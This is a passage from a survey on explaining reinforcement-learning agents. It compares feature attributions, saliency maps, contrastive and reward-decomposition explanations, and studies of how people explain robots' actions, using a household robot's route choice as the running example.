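An observer who learns that the floor is wet should expect a worse trip, because trips over a dry floor go better. But the robot benefits from knowing about the water, because it can then keep away from the stairs. Someone who saw only "wet floor: −0.85" might conclude that the water discouraged the long route, when in fact it encouraged it. This kind of mistake is a risk because several earlier studies applied Shapley values to an agent's estimate of future reward. According to Beechey and colleagues, those values explain predictions, and reading them as explanations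 of behaviour risks misunderstanding the agent.

### The question an attribution answers

Saliency maps and feature weights measure how much an output depends on an input in a given state, compared with the output when that input is removed in some specified way. For the robot, learning about the wet floor raises the chance of the long route by 0.35, averaged over the orders in which the robot could learn the facts.

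The owner who asks why the robot took the long route wants to know about the short route, the risk of a fall on it, and what the robot was trying to achieve or avoid. Neither the heat map over the robot's camera image nor the figure of 0.35 includes any of this. Every number in the last table would be the same if the 4 points that water takes off the short route's value stood for rusting wheels instead of falls.

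The figure also covers a single moment. The blurring method changes the current frame and holds the earlier ones fixed, so it cannot show what the agent is carrying over from them. Greydanus and colleagues tried to measure this separately by shrinking the values in the network's memory by 1%. In Pong and Breakout, the effect was largest just before the ball reached the paddle, but they admit that the policy may simply be sensitive to any disturbance at that point. Averaging over many moments does not produce a general account either. Beechey and colleagues prove that a feature's contribution to an action's probability always averages to zero over the states an agent visits, weighted by how often it visits them. The robot's values for wet and dry floors cancel out because each measures a departure from the robot's own average.

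Some of these gaps are easier to close than others. An explanation can include an alternative action by attributing the difference between two actions' scores, as with the weight of 4 above, instead of a single score. The inputs can also include a goal or a past event, like the blue key in the grid world, though a high score for the key would still not explain where the agent was taking it. Consequences are the hardest to add because they are not inputs. Even Beechey and colleagues, who favour Shapley values, accept that the values reveal neither causal mechanisms nor the agent's internal reasoning.

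### A guide that offers attributions for "why"

If attributions do not answer "why", it is fair to ask how they came to be the standard answer to it. Part of the reason may be guides like the one in Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, which grew out of the XAI question bank. It pairs each type of user question with explanation methods that product teams can download. For "why" it lists three kinds of answer:

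| The guide's suggestion for "why" | What the robot's owner would get |
|---|---|
| The key features behind the output (LIME, Shapley values) | Wet floor 0.35, full battery 0.15 |
| A rule that guarantees the output | If the floor is wet and the battery is full, take the long route |
| Similar cases with the same output | It also took the long route on Tuesday, when the floor was wet |

The rule is the most useful of the three because it would let the owner predict the next trip. It also shows that the robot takes the long route only when both conditions hold, which is hard to see from the two separate numbers. But all three describe only when the robot takes that route, and none mentions the stairs.

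The guide has a separate row for "why not" questions and suggests describing what would have to change for the output to be different. For the robot, the floor would have to be dry. This explanation involves an alternative but still gives no reason for preferring one route to the other.

The guide calls it a "suggestion only" and limits it to standard systems that make predictions or recommendations, where the pairing is sensible. The team tried the method on a program that predicts patients' risk of an unplanned hospital stay. One participant's questions included "Why this risk?" and "What are the main risk factors for this person?", and the team counted both as why-questions. A list of key features answers the second almost word for word. The program only makes a prediction, so the list has no goal to leave out. Applying the row to an agent causes trouble, because a user who asks why an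 agent acted is usually asking about its purpose.

The guide also depended on which methods were available. Liao, Pribić and their co-authors drew on surveys of existing methods and concentrated on those in current software toolkits. They therefore gave "why" questions the best match available, which may not be a good one.

### Testing what people read into the maps

Researchers usually look at a saliency map, watch the agent and work out a story that fits both. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how well such stories are supported. Among 90 papers that cited the main saliency methods for game-playing agents, they found 11 that used maps as evidence about behaviour. These 11 papers made 46 separate claims, 40 of which went beyond where the agent was "looking" and offered an explanation of its behaviour. Only 3 of the 46 had further experimental evidence,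 and for one of these, the evidence was more saliency maps from additional runs of the game.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations of their own, using versions of Atari games in which an experimenter can move objects around. Moving a wall of bricks produces an ordinary game screen, whereas a blur creates a picture that the game could never produce, and it is unclear what a network's reaction to such a picture means.

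In the game Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Strong agents often open a tunnel at one side of the wall and send the ball through it. Saliency maps are bright around the tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to recognise tunnels and aim at them. To test this well-known claim, researchers shifted the bricks sideways. If the claim were right, the bright patch should have moved with the tunnel, but it grew weaker or stronger depending on the direction of the shift. The pattern also failed to carry over when they mirrored the whole scene, including the ball and paddle, so whatever the agent had learned was tied to a location.

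Another test used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The score display was often as bright on the saliency map as the player's own figure, as though the agent were using the score to find its way. The researchers tried freezing the display, making it count down from 3,000, resetting it to zero at intervals and replacing it with random numbers. The agent earned less, by varying amounts, but the brightness of the display hardly changed. The map correctly showed that the display mattered, but not how the agent used it or which changes would do the most damage.

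Last, the researchers tested the idea that enemies in Amidar get brighter on the saliency map when they come close, because the agent has learned to avoid them. Over 1,000 frames, there was no consistent link between an enemy's distance and its brightness. One of the five enemies showed a weak but statistically significant correlation in the expected direction (−0.28), but it nearly disappeared (−0.03) when the researchers moved the enemy themselves.

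The experiments tested only three hypotheses about two games, and the researchers picked behaviours that looked unusual, interesting or popular, so the results do not show how often such interpretations are wrong. The inference from "these pixels affect the scores" to "the agent recognises tunnels" failed, but the results do not cast doubt on how the maps were calculated. Atrey and colleagues recommend using the maps to generate hypotheses and testing those by experiment. The field needed this advice, since 43 of 46 claims were untested.

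### Attributions and hypothetical changes

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a feature's positive score does not, in general, imply that increasing the feature would make the action more likely. If the wet floor scores +0.35, for example, more water may not make the agent more likely to take the long route.

A small example shows the problem. Two robots encounter puddles of five sizes, each equally often. The table gives the chance that each robot takes the long route:

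| Size of puddle | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 0.1 | 0.3 | **0.7** | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Robot B | 0.1 | 0.8 | **0.7** | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Today's puddle is size 2. If the puddle is the only feature, its attribution must equal the robot's chance of going the long way today minus its average chance, which is +0.2 for both robots. A slightly larger puddle would make robot A more likely to go the long way and robot B much less likely. The attribution doesn't show this difference because it compares today's puddle with all the others, not specifically with those close to it in size.

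The theorem extends this to many features. It covers every attribution method that meets two conditions. The scores must add up to the difference between the output and its average over some set of reference cases. And if the model is just a sum of separate effects, one for each feature, a feature must get the score that it would get on its own. Common versions of Shapley values meet both conditions, as does another popular method called integrated gradients. Now suppose that someone uses such scores to decide between two hypotheses about a model, for instance that its output rises with a certain feature or that it falls. Let the sensitivity be the chance of detecting the second hypothesis when it is true, and the specificity the chance of sticking with the first when that is true, both for the least favourable model. Then

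specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which is no better than tossing a coin. The proof works like the puddle example. For any score and any behaviour near the present input, one can construct a model that has both, by adjusting what it does far away. The model only has to be flexible enough to bend, and ordinary neural networks are.

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, because a result about the least favourable model might not matter much for real ones. They trained networks on eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images, and used attributions to guess whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Shapley values and integrated gradients did about as well as chance in nearly every case. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour close to the input, such as LIME, sometimes did much better on the tables.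 On images, where each feature was a single pixel, every method was close to chance. None of the networks was an agent, but a policy that maps a state to action scores is the same kind of function.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023), a paper on networks that attribute their outputs to groups of features, proves a different impossibility result that holds even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It also has a more encouraging result for methods that score groups. Groups might help with the robot's rule, for example, because "wet floor and full battery together" is closer to what the policy responds to than the separate scores of 0.35 and 0.15.

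Bilodeau and colleagues advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on altered inputs until the answer is clear. This can take many runs. In one of their examples, checking whether a model reacts to any of ten pixels takes roughly 20,000 runs. It would be far simpler for the robot's owner to put down a bigger puddle, real or simulated, and see which way the robot goes.

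### Misleading cues

Attributions are still useful to people who want to know about inputs. A developer about to release an agent, for example, may worry that its good performance relies on accidental correlations. Gajcin and Dusparic list detecting this problem among the main uses of explanations for developers.

Greydanus and colleagues built a test for it. They took three Atari games and added a row of "hint pixels" at the top of the screen, which encoded the move that an expert program would most probably make. They trained one set of agents to imitate the expert with these hints and another set with random values in the same place. Both sets matched or exceeded human scores, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play. The saliency maps separated them clearly in all three games, since the hint pixels lit up only for the agents that had learned to copy from them.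 (The researchers also showed maps like these to students, to see whether non-experts could spot the difference.)

Here the method tests what the developer wants to know, whether the agent depends on this part of the screen. The result is also compatible with the near-chance scores that Bilodeau and colleagues report for images, because they asked about small changes to single pixels chosen at random, whereas the hints were a strong cue and the blur removed them completely. Blurring a region and rerunning the network amounts to a small version of the direct testing they recommend.

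The researchers knew where to look because they had planted the cue themselves. Finding a cue that nobody suspects is harder. A dark patch is also weaker evidence than a bright one, because an agent may be able to get the same information from two places, as the car can from its arrow and its distance. Blurring either one alone then changes nothing, and both stay dark.

A saliency map can also prompt a search for an explanation that the map itself does not contain. Some of Greydanus and colleagues' agents played Ms. Pac-Man badly and kept running into the ghosts. The maps correctly showed that the ghosts had little influence on the action scores, but they did not explain why an agent would ignore the most dangerous things on the screen. The researchers then checked the rewards and found that the agent lost no points when a ghost caught it.

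## Why this action and not another

When a robot's owner asks why it took the long route, they usually have another route in mind. Philosophers call what happened the *fact* and the alternative the *foil*. A *contrastive explanation* gives the reason the agent took one action and not the foil. Several groups have built explanation methods around this idea. The methods differ in where the foil comes from and what they compare.

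### One action, several foils

A cause can explain an event to one person and not to another. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton gives the example of a famine in India. A peasant may explain it by the drought, which explains why there was a famine this year and not in other years. An official of the World Health Organization may point to the government's failure to store enough food, which explains why there was a famine in India and not in other countries.

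The robot's choice of the long route has several possible foils too:

| What the owner expected instead | An answer that fits |
|---|---|
| It goes past the stairs | It might fall there, and that outweighs the time and energy it would save |
| It stays where it is | It parks at its charger between jobs |
| It takes the short route, as it did yesterday | The floor is wet today |
| It takes the short route, as the neighbour's robot does | The neighbour's robot has rubber tracks and does not slip |

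The stairs are part of the first answer, but they cannot explain the change since yesterday because they were there yesterday too. A feature attribution comes closest to the answer about yesterday, because the 0.35 for the wet floor compares this trip with the robot's other trips, not with the other route.

Defining what makes a cause fit a foil is harder than it looks. One proposal is to explain the fact and show that it ruled out the foil, but Lipton objects that the two are often compatible. For example, people can ask why Smith and not Jones got paresis, a late effect of syphilis, even though Smith's illness did not protect Jones. The philosopher David Lewis proposed citing something that caused the fact but would not have caused the foil. By this test, an invitation from Monash University explains why Lewis went there and not to Oxford in 1979. But if Oxford had invited him too, the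 Monash invitation would still pass the test without explaining the choice.

Lipton concludes that the answer has to cite a difference, usually a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. The charger therefore doesn't explain why the robot took the long route, since the short route leads to the same charger. Lipton leaves open what to do when there are several differences and some favour the foil, as with the robot, whose long route is safer but slower.

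A contrastive question is often easier to answer than a plain one, because the explainer needs only the differences, not all the causes. Miller complains that most AI work on such questions instead gives two complete explanations and leaves the user to find the difference. He also reports that the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber disagree that all why-questions have a foil. They hold that some come from plain curiosity and call for an unbroken chain of causes. Someone who has just bought the robot might ask about its route out of such curiosity.

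*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) points out that people often confuse contrastive explanations with counterfactual ones. A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the input, such as a dry floor, that would have led to a different output. A contrastive explanation gives the difference between two outputs. The distinction is less clear when only two outputs are possible, because any change that takes the robot off the long route puts it on the short one. If there is also a route through the garden, the change might send the robot there, and the owner would learn nothing about the stairs.

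### Working out an unstated foil

Most of the why-questions in the household-robot dataset collected by Wachowiak and colleagues leave the foil unstated, though some are easy to complete. In the dataset, 26 questions are about a failure. In "Why did you bump into the bed?", for example, the foil is almost certainly not bumping into it. For "Why did you choose the orange?", Wachowiak and colleagues suggest the robot could check what other fruit was on the table. Miller mentions eye gaze, gestures and whatever was abnormal about the event as further clues. The robot can't just take the foil to be "anything else", because it would then have to list all the causes of what it did.

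People also misidentify the foil in a question. When someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he answered, "because that's where the money is". This explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the person asking presumably wanted to know why he robbed them at all.

In *Why Someone Asked "Why"*, Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) use Sutton's answer to introduce an experiment on how people infer foils. They wrote 15 short scenes, each with three possible foils, and divided 200 people into four groups. One group read a question such as "Why did Sally open the window?" and chose the foil they thought the questioner had in mind. The other three groups never saw the question. One judged what could happen next, another judged which alternative was closest to what did happen, and the third judged what could have happened instead.

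The judgments of what could have happened instead predicted the chosen foils best, with a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what could happen next. In one version of the window scene, Frank would like cooler air, and the air conditioning would work better than the window. A reader might at first expect Frank to do something about it. Once the reader knows that Sally opened the window, the most natural foil is that Sally turns on the air conditioning. A robot that has to guess the foil should therefore start with what it did and consider what its owner could have expected instead, which may not be the most similar action.

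Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same task to four language models. Llama-3.1-70B matched the most common human choice in 12 of the 15 scenes and GPT-5.2 in 10. Two much smaller models matched it in 6 and 5, compared with about 5 expected from guessing. These results may well understate what a current system can do, because the models had to answer with a single letter without reasoning first, and newer models have since surpassed all four. On the other hand, the scenes supplied the foils, whereas a real robot has to generate its own.

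The system can also ask the user, but this does not always help. In a pilot study reported in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026), lay users of a planning program often struggled to put their questions into words. The researchers added a component that suggests questions.

### Splitting the Q-value into parts

Reward decomposition supplies what Lipton's account lacks, a rule for differences that pull in opposite directions. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, have the designers divide the reward into types that people can understand. The agent learns a separate Q-value for each type, and these add up to the ordinary one:

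Q(s, a) = Σ<sub>c</sub> Q<sub>c</sub>(s, a)

Q<sub>c</sub> is the future reward of type c that the agent expects after taking action a. The agent still picks the action with the highest total. To explain why it preferred action a<sub>1</sub> to the foil a<sub>2</sub>, the method subtracts one set of parts from the other:

Δ<sub>c</sub> = Q<sub>c</sub>(s, a<sub>1</sub>) − Q<sub>c</sub>(s, a<sub>2</sub>)

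| Route | Arriving | Energy | Falling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | +7 | −2 | 0 | 5 |
| Short, past the stairs | +8 | −1 | −4 | 3 |
| Difference | −1 | −1 | +4 | +2 |

The subtraction removes whatever the two routes share. Arriving is by far the largest part of the long route's Q-value, but it counts against that route because the short route scores one point more for arriving. Showing only the parts of the chosen action's Q-value can therefore mislead. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) used such a display for a Pac-Man agent in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*. In one scene, they read the tallest bar, for eating ordinary pills, as the part that most affected the agent's behaviour. But if every other move led to just as many pills, the pills did not affect the agent's choice.

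Three differences are easy to read, but some agents have ten or more types of reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a *minimal sufficient explanation*. They add up the disadvantages of the chosen action, which for the long route come to 2, and look for the smallest set of advantages that adds up to more. The advantage for falling is enough by itself, because 4 is greater than 2. The owner is told that the robot was less likely to fall on the long route.

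The definition also covers the follow-up question of why all the listed advantages are needed. The method leaves out the smallest advantage, adds up the rest, and finds the smallest set of disadvantages that would outweigh that total. The robot has only one listed advantage, so nothing is left to outweigh and either of the two disadvantages is enough. They are equally large, so the method picks the first in alphabetical order. The full answer becomes "less likely to fall, though it arrives later".

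The saving is clearer with more parts. Suppose that the differences between the two routes were these:

| For the long route | | Against it | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | +4 | Arriving | −3 |
| Noise | +2 | Energy | −1.5 |
| Wear on the wheels | +1 | Blocking the hall | −0.5 |

The disadvantages total 5 points. Falling, at 4 points, does not outweigh them alone, but falling and noise together total 6. Without noise, two of the disadvantages, arriving and energy (4.5 together), would be enough to outweigh falling. The explanation keeps these four parts and drops wheel wear and the blocked hall.

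All this depends on the parts being accurate. Septon and colleagues trained their agents with an earlier method called HRA, which learns each part as if the agent would go on to do whatever is best for that part alone. Juozapaitis and colleagues show how this can fail in a grid game with cliffs, gold and treasure. An HRA agent in the square below the treasure should go up and take it, but it keeps moving right into a wall until the game ends. Its treasure part is learned as if the agent will still collect the treasure afterwards, and its gold part as if it will fetch the gold. Going up would end the game and lose the gold, so the agent rates every other move higher.

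Septon and colleagues argue that reward decomposition represents the agent's decisions faithfully, unlike saliency maps, which researchers compute after training. In one sense this is true even for the agent at the wall, because it chooses its action by adding up exactly these parts and picking the highest total. But the parts are wrong about what will happen next, and a user would probably take them as a forecast.

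Juozapaitis and colleagues fix this by updating every part on the assumption that the agent will next take the action with the best *total*. They prove that this method learns the correct parts when the values are stored in a table, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state. They also tested a version of Sarsa, whose values account for the random moves the agent makes during training. If designers switch those moves off afterwards, an explanation from Sarsa may include dangers the agent no longer faces.

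### Comparing the consequences of two policies

A Q-value measures the return expected if the agent takes one action and then follows its policy. This causes a problem when the robot chooses a small movement several times a second, as many robots do, rather than a whole route at once. After one step towards the stairs, the policy would lead it back to the long way. The two Q-values would therefore differ very little, and the comparison would not cover the route that the owner had in mind.

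The method of van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, accepts a whole course of action as the foil. In their example, an agent crosses a grid with a forest, traps and a monster. A user might ask why it goes up and then right instead of right until it hits a wall and then up. The method works like this:

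1. It turns the user's alternative into a policy by adding a bonus to the agent's Q-values: Q<sub>f</sub>(s, a) = Q<sub>t</sub>(s, a) + Q<sub>I</sub>(s, a). Here Q<sub>t</sub> is what the agent learned, and Q<sub>I</sub> favours the actions that the user named.
2. It simulates the agent's own policy and the foil policy from the present state, using a model of how the environment responds.
3. It translates the states and results into terms the user knows, such as "in the forest" or "next to the monster". Small classifiers, trained in advance, do the translating.
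4. It reports the consequences that appear in one simulation and not in the other.

The bonus has an adjustable size and fades with distance from the present state. Van der Waa and colleagues prefer it to forcing the agent along the user's route because the agent can still leave that route when doing so is better in the long run. The foil then reflects how this agent would carry out the user's idea. But if the agent strays too far from the route, the foil is no longer the behaviour the user asked about.

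Many explanations of single actions rely on expected outcomes. Saulières counts 16 works that describe these outcomes as states and 10 that describe them as rewards. States are easier to picture, but they don't show their value to the agent. Van der Waa and colleagues partly address this by marking each outcome as good or bad.

The simulation can also miss rare events. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest following the most probable transition at every step, which gives a single path for each policy. The robot's −4 for falling is an average over trips that mostly end safely, so on the most probable path past the stairs it doesn't fall. It arrives early and saves energy, so the reported difference would make the long route look like a mistake. Van der Waa and colleagues also mention keeping all the possible paths with their probabilities instead, which seems necessary for an agent that avoids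 unlikely disasters.

*Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (2020) criticises the method for other reasons. Simulating at the moment of explanation can require a lot of computation or be impossible, and the results are not directly linked to the calculation that made the agent prefer its action. The paper instead proposes an agent that predicts how much of various features its actions will bring, with a network that computes the agent's preferences from these predictions, so that the explanation and the decision use the same numbers. Reward decomposition is the special case in which the features are the types of reward and the network only adds them up. The paper also extends minimal sufficient explanations to networks that combine the features in more complicated ways.

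### Two futures on one screen

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) presents COViz, a method that shows the user the outcomes of the agent's chosen action and an alternative, rather than describing them in words. At each state, the method forces the agent to take its second-best action, then lets it follow its normal policy for a few more steps (seven in the user studies). In the paper's demonstration, the agent drives a green car among blue ones on a simulated motorway. A red rectangle marks where the car would have gone and moves away from the real car as the two paths diverge.

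The method needs a simulator that it can reset to an earlier state, but not reward types or trained classifiers. All runs happen in advance, so the user does not have to wait for an answer.

Its weak point is the choice of foil. Amitai and colleagues assume that the agent's second-best action is the most relevant alternative, and leave foils chosen by the user to future work. But the user can't see how the agent ranks its actions. Someone may wonder why the car did not brake because braking seemed obvious to them, even though the agent ranked it last. The experiment with Sally and the window also suggests that people choose a foil by thinking about what someone could have expected, which the agent's values do not measure.

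Forcing only one action also brings back the problem of the robot that steps towards the stairs and then turns round. This matters less on a motorway, where a single lane change can lead to a different situation.

Amitai and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not explicitly answer "why". It shows what would have happened, and the viewer has to work out why the agent prefers its own choice. They therefore combine it with reward decomposition, which shows the parts of both Q-values beside the two paths, and they tested this combination on users. For the robot, the paths would show the stairs, and the bars would show that it avoids them because it might fall.

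### Learning where the rewards have influence

Reward decomposition requires designers to build the agent in a certain way. In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022) wanted a method that works with any learning algorithm and leaves the agent unchanged. In their main example, which resembles the household robot, an agent takes the longer way round a wall, and the user asks why it did not take the shorter way past some stairs.

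They train extra models, called influence predictors, while the agent is learning. Each predictor covers one source of reward, such as the goal or the stairs, and learns from the same experience as the agent:

U<sub>c</sub>(s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>) = |r<sup>c</sup><sub>t+1</sub>| + γ max<sub>a′</sub> U<sub>c</sub>(s<sub>t+1</sub>, a′)

Here r<sup>c</sup> is the reward from source c, and the bars remove its sign, so a large penalty counts as a strong influence, just as a large prize does. When the user proposes an alternative action or sequence of actions, the method simulates the agent's path and the user's, averages each predictor over each path, and reports the sources whose averages differ. A template turns the result into a sentence in which the agent says that it fears falling down the stairs and that the other way feels safer. The words about feelings come from the template, since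 the predictors output only numbers.

The formula assumes that the agent will next take the best action *for that source*, which for the stairs is the action that leads most directly to a fall. The predictor therefore measures how strongly the stairs would count for an agent that headed for them, not how likely this agent is to fall. If the household robot could drive off the top step on purpose, its stairs predictor would be high near the stairs even on a dry floor, when the robot takes the short route safely. The influences also don't add up to the Q-value, so they can identify the stairs as the relevant difference but can't show that the risk of a fall outweighs the time and energy saved.

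### Putting the alternative into the plan

Some agents plan all their actions before they move. A planner uses a model of the robot and its surroundings to find a plan that reaches the goal efficiently without breaking any constraints. To answer a contrastive question, it can add the user's alternative as another constraint, plan again and compare the two plans. For the household robot, the new constraint would be "pass the stairs". The planner would then compare its original plan with the best one that includes the stairs, which is a sensible version of the owner's idea.

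When no such plan exists, the system built by Fouilhé and colleagues looks for the smallest sets of goals that cannot all be met. In their example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a sports match, but dinner and the match both take up the evening. If the plan includes the match and the parent asks how to find time to cook, the answer is to cancel the match. A conventional planner finds the conflict, and a language model translates the question into formal terms and the answer into ordinary language.

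In *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning*, Brandão, Canal and colleagues deal with the detailed movements of a robot's body, where it is hard for a user to draw an alternative that is possible. In one of their simulations, a robot reaches for a handle from the side, and an imagined user asks why it does not approach from the front. The path the user draws would make the robot bump into an object behind it. The planner finds the nearest path that avoids the collision, asks whether the user meant that one, and explains that the original path is better by the measure it uses to compare paths.

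Telling a robot's owner only that the chosen action had a lower cost explains little. Brandão and colleagues recognise this and suggest adding what contributes to the difference in cost. They also list other kinds of answer, such as a constraint that the alternative would break, a part of the robot that is too short or too heavy, or an obstacle that someone could move.

Often the user asks because they don't know a fact that the planner's model includes. *Model reconciliation* is the search for that missing fact. Suppose the owner thinks the floor is dry. They would then value the short route at 7 and the long one at 5, so the robot's choice of the long route looks like a mistake. Once the owner learns that the floor is wet, the short route drops to 3 and the choice makes sense to them. An owner who mopped the floor already knows it is wet and needs a different fact, perhaps that the robot's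 wheels slip on wet tiles. The robot therefore needs an estimate of what the owner believes as well as a model of the house.

### Alternatives that the agent never tried

Suppose the owner asks why the robot did not go through the garden, where it has never been. A neural network still produces Q-values for the garden, and reward decomposition splits them into parts. The explanation might be that the garden scores −6 for falling. This may be the real reason the robot stayed indoors, even though nobody knows how risky the garden is.

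Juozapaitis and colleagues stress that their explanations need accurate values for the actions an agent rejects, and that the agent can learn these values only by trying those actions. In their experiments, the agents still made random moves a tenth of the time at the end of training. This is easy in a simulation, but random moves could damage a physical robot, and few owners would accept that risk for better explanations.

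Influence predictors have the same weakness because they learn only from the agent's experience. So does van der Waa and colleagues' method if it has to learn its model of the environment. COViz can run the alternative in its simulator, but the agent may behave oddly in situations it never learned to handle. A planner does best because it can calculate a route that no robot has taken, as long as its map is right. For a learned agent, an explanation should include how often the agent has tried the alternative. This is simple to count in a small environment, but none of these methods reports it.

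### Parts that mean nothing to the user

Juozapaitis and colleagues also tried reward decomposition on a game in which a spacecraft has to land on a pad. The game rewards a safe landing and penalises a crash, but it also includes *shaping rewards*, which designers add to guide learning, such as those for low speed and getting closer to the pad. Near the ground, the explanation of whether the craft fires its main engine consisted mainly of the rewards for speed and distance to the pad. The rewards for landing and crashing contributed little, although one would expect the danger of a crash to decide the choice.

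This is useful to a developer because it shows that the agent is pursuing the hints more than the goal. A passenger who asked why the engine fired would probably find "to avoid a crash" much clearer, but that answer would not be faithful. Renaming the parts does not solve the problem, because the agent's decisions depend on what the designers rewarded, not on what the passenger worries about.

Some rewards can't be split into parts. A chess program rewarded only for winning has a single reward type, so every move it prefers has the same explanation. The predicted features in the embedded self-predictions paper could help here, because designers can choose features that are not rewards, such as captured pieces. Van der Waa and colleagues' classifiers also let designers choose the terms, but with both methods users can only get explanations in terms chosen beforehand.

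### When the user's alternative is better

Sometimes the owner is right and the robot should have taken the other route. Miller distinguishes justifying a decision, which means showing why it was good, from explaining how the system reached it. A bad decision can still be explained even though it can't be honestly justified.

The planners of Brandão and colleagues can explain why they did not choose a path the user suggests. In one simulation, a robot had to reach a shelf, and its planner had 10 seconds to find a path. An imagined user asked why the path did not go to the left of a table. The planner ran again with more time and stopped when it found a path close to the user's. The explanation was that it would have found that path with 30 seconds. Their other planner compares the costs of the two paths. If the user's path is no worse, the explanation is that the planner would have needed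 a starting guess closer to that path.

Reward decomposition offers no such answer, because it uses the agent's own estimates and the agent always chooses the action those estimates rank highest. A minimal sufficient explanation therefore exists for every mistake of this kind, and it looks just like the explanation of a good decision. For the agent stuck at the wall, the explanation is that it expected extra gold. Someone who knows the game can see that this makes no sense, but a newcomer might be convinced.

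Running both alternatives in a simulator independently checks the agent's estimates. If the foil repeatedly earns more reward than the agent's choice, the estimates are probably wrong, and the parts help locate the error.

Model reconciliation can go wrong in a similar way. If the floor has dried but the robot's faulty sensor still registers it as wet, the owner is right and the robot's model needs correcting. Telling the owner that the floor is wet would instead settle the disagreement in the robot's favour.

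## Goals, intentions and reasons

If a robot takes a long route because a faulty sensor registers a dry floor as wet, "because the floor was wet" is a false explanation. The owner could still say that the robot *thought* the floor was wet and wanted to avoid a fall. People explain each other's mistakes this way too, by citing what the person believed and wanted.

### How people explain deliberate action

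Much of the research on these explanations comes from the psychologist Bertram Malle. Knobe and Malle, in *Self and Other in the Explanation of Behavior*, define a *reason* as a belief, a desire or a valuing (such as liking something) in light of which someone formed an intention to act. They compare two explanations of why a woman called Jessie punished her son. "Because she thought that he was the one who broke the window" gives her reason. "Because she is a tyrant" does not, since Jessie would never have thought, "I am a tyrant, so I should punish him." Her character may explain how she came to have her reason, in which case it is part of the reason's *causal history*.

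Miller describes another element of Malle's model, the *enabling factor*, which explains how an action succeeded but not why anyone intended it. Things that nobody did on purpose have only causes. For the robot, the four kinds of explanation might be:

| Kind of explanation | The robot's version |
|---|---|
| Reason | It thought the floor was wet and wanted to avoid a fall |
| Causal history of a reason | It fell down the stairs many times during training |
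| Enabling factor | It got to the charger because the hall door was open |
| Cause of something unintended | It skidded because there was water under its wheels |

A full reason combines a belief with a desire, but people seldom give both. Miller reports research in which they favoured desires and left out beliefs that were already clear to the listener.

Knobe and Malle argue that people give more reasons for their own actions than for other people's, mainly because they know their own reasons and often have to guess at anyone else's. A robot has this advantage only if its designers make it store something that can serve as a reason.

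### Explanations of robots and self-driving cars

People seem to explain machines in much the same way. In *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017) showed 90 university students pictures of a character called Ellis in a kitchen. Ellis was a woman for 47 of the students and a humanoid robot for the other 43. Captions described eight behaviours, such as mopping the floor, burning a cake and lying about having cooked dinner. The students rated how intentional each behaviour was on a seven-point scale, and how plausible seven kinds of cause were.

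The average rating for intention was 4.14 for the woman and 4.16 for the robot. The plausibility ratings were also similar in about 80% of the comparisons, and most of the differences concerned goals and personality traits. Students rated a conscious goal as a more plausible cause of the burnt cake when the robot had baked it (2.3, against 1.4 for the woman), though not very plausible in either case. They also thought the robot had less control over its actions, especially lying.

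The students could only rate the causes listed on the questionnaire, and a caption that says Ellis "lies" already implies an intention. Maartje de Graaf and Malle avoided this problem in a later study by analysing explanations that people gave in their own words. Thellman and de Graaf, in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, cite both studies as evidence that people spontaneously use the same tools to explain robots and humans. The match is not complete, though. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025), most of the human-like explanations that people expected from robots cited perception, desire or thinking, and very few cited feelings.

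Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, ran a larger study in two parts. First, 54 people watched short animations of traffic, seven each from a set of 14, and wrote about the actions of a blue car. Half of them read that it was a "self-driving car" and the other half that it was a "car". Everyone responded to four prompts. One asked only for a description, and the table shows the other three, each with a well-rated response to a scene in which the car turns a corner and stops at a crossing:

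| Prompt | What writers had to do | Example, paraphrased | Average rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Explain why the car took these actions over others to reach its goal | It wanted to obey the law and keep the pedestrians safe | 4.8 |
| Mechanism | Explain how the scene influenced the car | Two pedestrians were waiting, and the turn was sharp | 4.78 |
| Counterfactual | Describe changes that would make the car act differently | With no pedestrians, it could have sped up at once | 4.33 |

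Then 382 other people rated the 986 usable responses to these three prompts. Responses to the purpose and mechanism prompts scored slightly higher than counterfactual ones (regression coefficients of 0.09 and 0.10), but asking for a purpose worked no better than asking about influences. Raters gave higher scores to responses they thought dealt more with the car's goals, desires or intentions, whichever prompt the writer had answered. This judgment was the best predictor of both quality and trust. However, the same people made both judgments, so some may have seen more purpose in a response because they liked it.

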